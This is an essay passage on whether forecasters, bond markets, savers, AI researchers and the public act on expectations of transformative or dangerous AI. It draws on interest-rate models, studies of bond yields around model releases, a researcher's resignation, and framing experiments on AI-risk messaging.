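After Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The best-known precedent, which Williams describes, is a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into a computer to do it. Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, not proposing the proof as a warning sign. Claude also needed far less computing power than the AI in his example.

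Changing a criterion can also be legitimate. The Clay institute's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's solution relies on one. Scientific American reported that the problem "as written, is solved", but that many experts had imagined it without the force and may regard the solution as a loophole. They have a mathematical reason to want a solution without the force. But judges have to score a forecast against the problem as written, because otherwise they could choose the standard after seeing the answer.

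Kokotajlo faces the clearest test of this kind, since he expects superintelligence in 2027. Suppose he gives an intelligence explosion a 40% chance of happening in 2027 and a 20% chance in 2028, for a total of 60% before 2029. If 2027 passes without one, his chance for 2028 should be 20 ÷ (100 − 40), or about 33%. If he still says 60% in January 2028, he will need new evidence to justify it.

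## Whether people and markets act on the expectation

A forecaster risks very little by publishing a date for superintelligence. But anyone who believes the date has to decide how much to save, what to invest in and where to work, and the last of the five tests is about these decisions. Interest rates reflect the saving and borrowing of millions of people, so economists have looked at them for signs that investors expect transformative AI.

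### Why hope and fear should both raise interest rates

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting transformative AI should push up long-term real interest rates, whether people think it will make them rich or kill them. A real interest rate is what a lender earns above inflation. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to pay more for the money that remains. Economists express this in a rule:

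real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it in a year. Aversion to uneven consumption is how strongly they want to spread their spending evenly over time. Chow and his co-authors set impatience at 1% and aversion at 1. If the economy grows by 2% a year and nobody fears extinction, the real interest rate is 1% + 2%, or 3%. If people are instead certain that growth will be 30%, the rate is 31%.

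Suppose growth stays at 2%, but investors in December 2026 see a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over four years, this is a risk of about 2.6% a year, so the rate on a four-year loan should rise from 3% to 5.6%. If the danger ended in 2030, the rate on a thirty-year loan would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, because the same 10% is spread over thirty years. Investors could therefore be quite frightened about this decade without long-term rates moving much.

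Uncertainty also weakens the effect of growth on interest rates. Suppose investors see a one-in-five chance that 30% growth will start immediately and last ten years. The ten-year interest rate should then rise by only about two points, less than the 5.6 points that would be a fifth of the 28-point increase. An extra dollar is worth most to investors if the boom never comes, so that possibility has more influence on the rate.

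Chow and his co-authors built a model that allows for such uncertainty. In it, transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings 30% growth. They ran the model with several timelines, counted from the start of 2023.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
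| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

With the 45% timeline, raising the share of disasters from none to all raised the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so it is hard to infer from the rate whether investors are hopeful or afraid. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years.

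Individual behaviour gives some support to the part of the argument about death. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around sixty years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Nobody has comparable evidence about a danger to the whole species.

The argument about growth has exceptions, and *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) concedes some of them. Growth might bring new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, that make people want money later. People might also care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours, in which case growth that enriched everybody equally would give them no reason to save less. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

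### Rates have risen, for several possible reasons

Real rates are much higher now than when Chow and his co-authors made their argument. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years but still within historical norms. By August it was around 3%. The ten-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

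If AI had caused the whole rise in the 30-year rate since 2022, about 1.4 points, the table would imply that investors put the chance of transformative AI within about two decades somewhat above 20%. But the rise has other possible causes. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) lists heavy government borrowing, strong economic growth and expected increases in central bank rates. AI companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had also issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. This borrowing can raise interest rates even if no saver expects transformative AI, because the companies compete with other borrowers for the same money.

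Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for high long-term yields, the returns investors earn on bonds. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the first week of November, and Brooks reasoned that yields should have fallen too if AI had been holding them up, but they didn't. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) describes how yields did fall during October's sell-off, when frightened investors bought government bonds for safety. A week of trading is too short to separate these influences, and neither episode shows what investors think AI will do to society by 2040.

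Chow and his co-authors had challenged people with short timelines to bet on rising rates by selling borrowed government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. Rates rose after the end of 2022, so someone who made the bet then would probably have made money, but the rise may have had causes other than AI.

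### What happens to bonds when a new model appears

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) avoids some of this trouble by studying changes around particular dates. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors think AI could change the whole economy, an impressive model should affect even the price of US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

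Yields fell around these releases. At some maturities the average fall was more than ten basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point, and it lasted about six weeks after the release. It usually began beforehand, perhaps because some outsiders had already used the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how the median forecast moved on the stricter Metaculus question about general AI. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

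To test whether chance could explain the falls, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also corrected for having tested many kinds of bond. For the 17 releases, a result this extreme would occur by chance 0.7% of the time over three weeks on either side of the release, and 4% over six weeks. For all 30 releases, the figures were 3.9% and 13%. The well-known ten-basis-point fall comes from all 30 releases over the longer period, which is the weakest of these four results.

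The releases were also close together. Sixteen of them came in 2025, and every trading day that year was within about six weeks of at least one. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but they acknowledge that it does this fully only if bonds respond to every release in the same way. They still found falls around the 17 releases when they left out any three dates, including GPT-4's release four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Oddly, neither the S&P 500 share index nor Nvidia's shares showed a comparable response.

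### Why good news might lower yields

A fall in rates is puzzling because the rule predicts that more powerful AI should raise them. Taken literally, the fall would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy with no scarcity. Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, the average release would need to have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

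Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 percentage points. Investors would have had to put the yearly chance of extinction or limitless plenty at 2.9% or more in November 2022, and then give up most of that expectation while AI improved rapidly. This is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the model's assumptions restrictive and discuss three other explanations.

One explanation for lower yields is that the gains from AI will be unequal. If the gains go to people who own shares, workers who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy grows. They would then save more, which lowers yields. Another is a savings glut, because wealthy households save a larger share of their money and would put some of their gains from AI into government bonds. A third is that growth from AI could raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer. The evidence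 for this explanation is weak, since the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

In a related study, Daniel Björkegren compared these companies' closed models, which they keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This would make sense if investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, to their own sample, their results were similar.

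None of the three explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Those releases may not have been disappointing in every respect. The average forecast on another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, rose slightly even around those 13.

The first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI*, appeared in July 2025. A later 2025 version covered only model releases from 2023 and 2024, and readers could easily take the fall in yields it reported as a sign of disbelief. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The 2026 version concludes from a similar fall that investors take the possibility seriously, because they wouldn't otherwise trade government bonds differently when a model comes out. This is reasonable if the falls are real, but taking a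 possibility seriously is much weaker than expecting it. A bond price also combines the decisions of many traders, some of whom may have no opinion about transformative AI.

### Saving for a retirement that may not come

Individual decisions are easier to connect to a belief. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that he expects everything to be fully automated before he could use any retirement savings, if people are still around. Fear of death and the prospect of automation both make a pension seem less useful, which is consistent with the interest-rate rule.

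When someone stops saving, that is good evidence of belief because it will hurt them later if the belief is wrong. The evidence is imperfect because spending the money is pleasant in the meantime, and telling a journalist about the decision can also show commitment to a cause.

Continuing to save is much weaker evidence of disbelief. In a 2023 post for people worried about AI, Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the worry, told them to keep saving for retirement mostly as they otherwise would. A simple calculation supports his advice. Suppose a worker would normally divide her money equally between her working life and an equally long retirement, but now thinks there is a 70% chance that savings will be worthless when she retires. With the same aversion to uneven consumption as in the interest-rate example, and ignoring interest, she should cut her saving from 50% of her money to about 23%. She should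 still save because being poor in old age would be very bad in the other 30% of cases. Elon Musk's advice not to worry about retirement savings doesn't account for this risk.

AI could also make savings more valuable. If machines take over most work, people may have to live on what they own, and someone who loses her job five years before AI brings abundance will need money to cover the gap. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that accept lower returns because they expect wealth to have strategic value once transformative AI arrives. People who expect this have more reason to save than people who don't. Even so, in the model, these expectations put upward pressure on interest rates well before the technology exists.

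It is more informative to ask how someone's saving changed when their timeline did. A person who moved her expected date for AGI from 2060 to 2030 without reconsidering her pension, her mortgage or her children's education may not have thought through what she believes. If so, Neil Levy would say her belief has little content. If she reconsidered them and changed nothing, her reasons would be better evidence of what she believes than her bank balance.

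### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He said that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

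Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by resigning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at the company for four months and would have begun to own his shares after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just criticised that company too, which wouldn't help their price. He did gain a great deal of attention, but his resignation is difficult to explain as a sales pitch for either company.

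His resignation is strong evidence of what he believes, but weaker evidence of what his colleagues believe. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post, Huamani reports. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that the company's head of alignment, who works on making AI pursue the goals people intend, echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for such powerful systems. These statements are hard to dismiss as advertising, since a company rarely benefits when its staff say it can't yet make its future product safe. But they come from a few people who chose to speak, and "could kill us all" could mean anything from a 1% chance to a 90% chance.

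He told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic sacrifice safety, but thought that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify going faster.

### Why people who are afraid keep building

Coxon asked other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Most of them stay, which seems odd if they share his fear. Sceptics can take their staying as a sign that the fear isn't real.

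But someone who fears AI can have a good reason to stay at a company building it. Suppose a safety researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, that other people would build it without her, and that her work would reduce the chance to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, her work would save eight million lives in expectation, far more than almost anyone could save in another job. If her work instead helps the company move faster and raises the chance to 10.1%, then by the same arithmetic she should leave. She probably can't measure either effect, and she will be tempted to believe the estimate that lets her keep an interesting, well-paid job.

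Others may accept the danger because they expect enormous benefits, such as cures for the diseases that would otherwise kill them or their parents. They may sincerely believe in both the danger and the benefits, though they are also taking the risk for billions of people who haven't agreed to it. Some people fail to act on what they believe, like smokers who know that smoking kills.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build an atomic bomb. The fact that his colleagues stayed doesn't show that they thought the bomb was harmless. Similarly, Coxon's decision shows that fear of AI can determine a person's career choices, but his colleagues' decisions don't show that they are unafraid. Researchers who say they stay only because a rival would otherwise win could make this easier to check by saying in advance what would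 make them leave. If the rival then agreed to an enforceable pause and these researchers opposed it, the race would no longer explain their behaviour.

### What investors in data centres are betting on

The largest bets on AI are in data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets in 2025, and that forecasters expect them to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. The companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match this spending. A company wouldn't spend this much merely to make its public statements about AI more convincing, so somebody in charge presumably expects AI to earn a great deal.

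AI companies could earn a great deal without transforming society. If they spend $760 billion in a year on equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a 10% return, the equipment has to bring in about $200 billion a year after running costs. If the companies kept spending at this rate, they would eventually need about $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3% of the American economy. That is an extraordinary sum for one industry, but 30% growth would add more than $9 trillion to the American economy in a single year. Halperin thinks AI companies could keep making a lot of money in something like the boom of the late 1990s, without growth anywhere near 30%. He also notes that people in San Francisco are staking their careers and tens of billions of dollars on a much larger change.

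AI could also transform society without rewarding shareholders. Competition might force companies to sell it cheaply, governments might take most of the profits, or the AI might kill the shareholders. Even the expectation of a prosperous future could lower share prices today if it raised interest rates, because investors would then pay less for profits due in the 2030s.

The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is difficult to read as a loss of faith in transformative AI. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5%, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Slower construction could delay powerful AI as well as profits, so investors may have come to expect powerful AI later.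 But they could have had all these worries without changing their minds about what AI could eventually do. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., even though, as Williams reported, an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

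## How framing changes public opinion

Politicians have to consider voters' opinions before backing something as drastic as a ban on superintelligence. Company leaders, campaigners and journalists choose how to describe AI to those voters. To find out how much that choice matters, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions probably caused the difference.

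### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people discuss risks in public, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite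 real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points.

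The best evidence that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms came from the second experiment. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third experiment, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher. Based on the published figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that third result.

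Participants thought present harms were much more likely than a catastrophe, but they expected a catastrophe, if one happened, to have about the same impact. Taken literally, these ratings make a threat to humanity's survival about as serious as biased software. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates job losses nine out of ten can rate extinction only one point higher. People may also have been reporting a general feeling about AI rather than comparing the outcomes.

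In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. In the experiments, ordinary people answered questions after reading five headlines. Many had presumably already heard warnings of extinction by 2024, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines, not of a year's news coverage.

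The complaint is often about legislators and journalists, whom the experiments didn't study. Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. A survey participant can give both extinction and bias a high rating, but a parliamentary committee with limited time may have to choose between them. Testing this version of the claim would require counting hearings, articles and research grants before and after a prominent warning, such as the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Even then, it would be hard to know what legislators and editors would have done without the warning.

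### Longer articles have larger effects

Short messages about AI may do little to change support for developing it. In an experiment Bingaman and colleagues reported in 2021, 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a single hopeful sentence and 55% of those who read a single sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity".

A 2025 study in *Science Communication* used mock news articles of a little over 400 words. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans each read an article on AI's benefits, an article on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, education and public safety. On education, the benefits article promised lessons tailored to each pupil, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write.

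On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points and the worrying one lowered them by 0.80. The hopeful article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the worrying one lowered it by 0.67. The study reports the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The worrying article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and reduced trust in science generally, while the hopeful article had no clear effect on either.

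The warnings therefore shifted people's opinions at least twice as far as the promises did. This may not be true of warnings in general, because the researchers tested only one article of each kind, and the worrying one may simply have been more persuasive.

The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than thirty seconds on the article page. The control group had no article to read, so this rule couldn't remove impatient readers from it. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If patient readers have different opinions about AI than impatient ones, some of each article's apparent effect could come from removing impatient readers only from the article groups. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same rule applied to both groups.

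### Being the weakest message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI people say would make them act. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans were surveyed on eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of fifteen questions, respondents saw four messages and chose which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last.

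This method ranks themes against each other, so one has to come last. Even if all eighteen messages made a person eager to sign a petition, she would still have to name one in every four as the least effective. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure anyone's opinions before and after. Their results support the conclusion that extinction was the weakest of these six themes overall, but not their claim that it is "ineffective". Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth.

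Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can also lower a theme's average a lot. A message about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the score for mental health. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, but acknowledge they didn't test these explanations. A simpler possibility is that many people consider extinction unlikely.

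The team works for advocacy and campaign organisations and takes the risk of extinction seriously. It still recommends talking about jobs and children, hoping that public pressure will lead to safety tests and independent audits that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A campaigner who follows this advice may sincerely believe everything she says about jobs, but she will have chosen the subject strategically, and her audience won't learn from it what she fears most.

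### The Harvard book event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, moderated the discussion and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction, or something similarly bad for humanity, rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

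People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, which makes the change look larger than it was. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 whose answers changed, 29 gave a higher estimate and six a lower one.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title are probably more open to its argument than most. Only 89 of about 180 attendees answered both surveys, and some of the 40 who answered only the first may have left because they weren't convinced.

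The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data would be 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upwards, at the rate observed, as they would be if people were equally likely to move either way. This makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that the arguments persuaded anyone. People who had just listened to Soares knew which answer he would prefer, and some may have given it out of politeness, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this problem. A stronger study would randomly send half the people who had signed up for the talk to an equally alarming lecture on another subject.

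Newcomers' estimates moved furthest. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The groups are tiny, but one would expect this pattern if most newcomers started without a settled estimate.

### What remained after two months

The headline experiments, the mock-article studies and the Harvard surveys all measured opinion soon after participants had read or heard the message. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed some of its participants again about two months later.

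Their first survey, in October and November 2024, covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It was about AI, automation and jobs, not superintelligence. Some participants read a statement by an imaginary politician, and others read no statement. The optimistic politician promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. To continue, participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read.

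The table shows the effect of each statement, in percentage points, compared with reading none.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want government action, but no more willing to sign a petition. It raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic beforehand, so it seems to have introduced a worry they hadn't considered much rather than strengthened an existing one.

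Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. They found no difference between the groups in how many people wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies people preferred.

The follow-up was much smaller than the first survey, so it could have missed a weak effect. If the returning participants were spread evenly across the four groups, a difference between two groups would need to be about five percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The follow-up would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's full 6.7-point effect, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. Battiston and colleagues also mention that between the surveys, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government fell. Everyone in a given country lived through the same events, whichever statement they had read, so the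 events explain the result only if they made people forget the statements.

A frame can change how someone answers a survey without giving them a lasting belief. Reading about job losses brings job losses to mind, and people draw on whatever is in mind when they answer. Question wording can have a similar effect on AI researchers' forecasts. The public may be especially easy to influence because most people know little about how AI works. Battiston and colleagues asked whether language models such as ChatGPT rely on prediction, fixed rules or a copy of how the human brain works. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, which is fewer than if everyone had guessed.

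Framing may still have lasting effects. These participants read one statement once, whereas companies and campaigners repeat their messages for years.

Even people's immediate answers were a poor guide to action. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The polling company was partly responsible, because it made the researchers put the link at the end of the survey, after other questions. Still, signing takes only a minute and costs nothing.

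### People who already expect the end

Some people already expect the world to end, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues, describes a questionnaire that measures such beliefs along five dimensions:

1. How soon the end will come.
2. Whether humans will cause it.
3. Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it.
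4. How much control the person feels they have over it.
5. Whether it will be good or bad.

*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of the 1,409 Americans surveyed expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers first developed the questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. The national figure could be different because they recruited from six religious groups, including Jews and Muslims, who are small minorities in the United States.

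Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some of these people expect human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet by something like a comet. Someone looking forward to utopia and someone dreading a nuclear war could give the same answer about when the end will come.

The researchers then asked each participant about one randomly chosen kind of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants said how serious it was and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10% of national income, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that those who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, saw greater danger and were more willing to support such action. Those who thought God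 would cause it were less willing.

This counts against the idea that people who expect the world to end stop caring about the future. People who fear an AI catastrophe usually expect humans to cause it, so on this evidence they would probably demand action rather than wait passively. But only about 280 people would have answered questions about technological risks, and that category also included disinformation, so the survey can't show how beliefs about the end of the world affect opinions on AI.

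All of these results are correlations. The team chose at random which risk each person considered, but couldn't assign beliefs about God or the end of the world. Alarm about AI might lead someone to believe that the end is near, rather than the belief causing the alarm. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the patterns remained after the team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories. This makes some other explanations less likely, but it can't establish whether the belief or the alarm came first. The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be a good thing were also more likely to support extreme action against the risks.

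The questionnaire also records what people believe only at the moment they answer. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) lists among its limitations that it doesn't measure how often the beliefs come to mind or how much their strength varies between situations. Van Leeuwen's theory depends on both. A person who expects the world to end within her lifetime might think about it whenever she makes a long-term plan, or only in church, and could get the same score either way.
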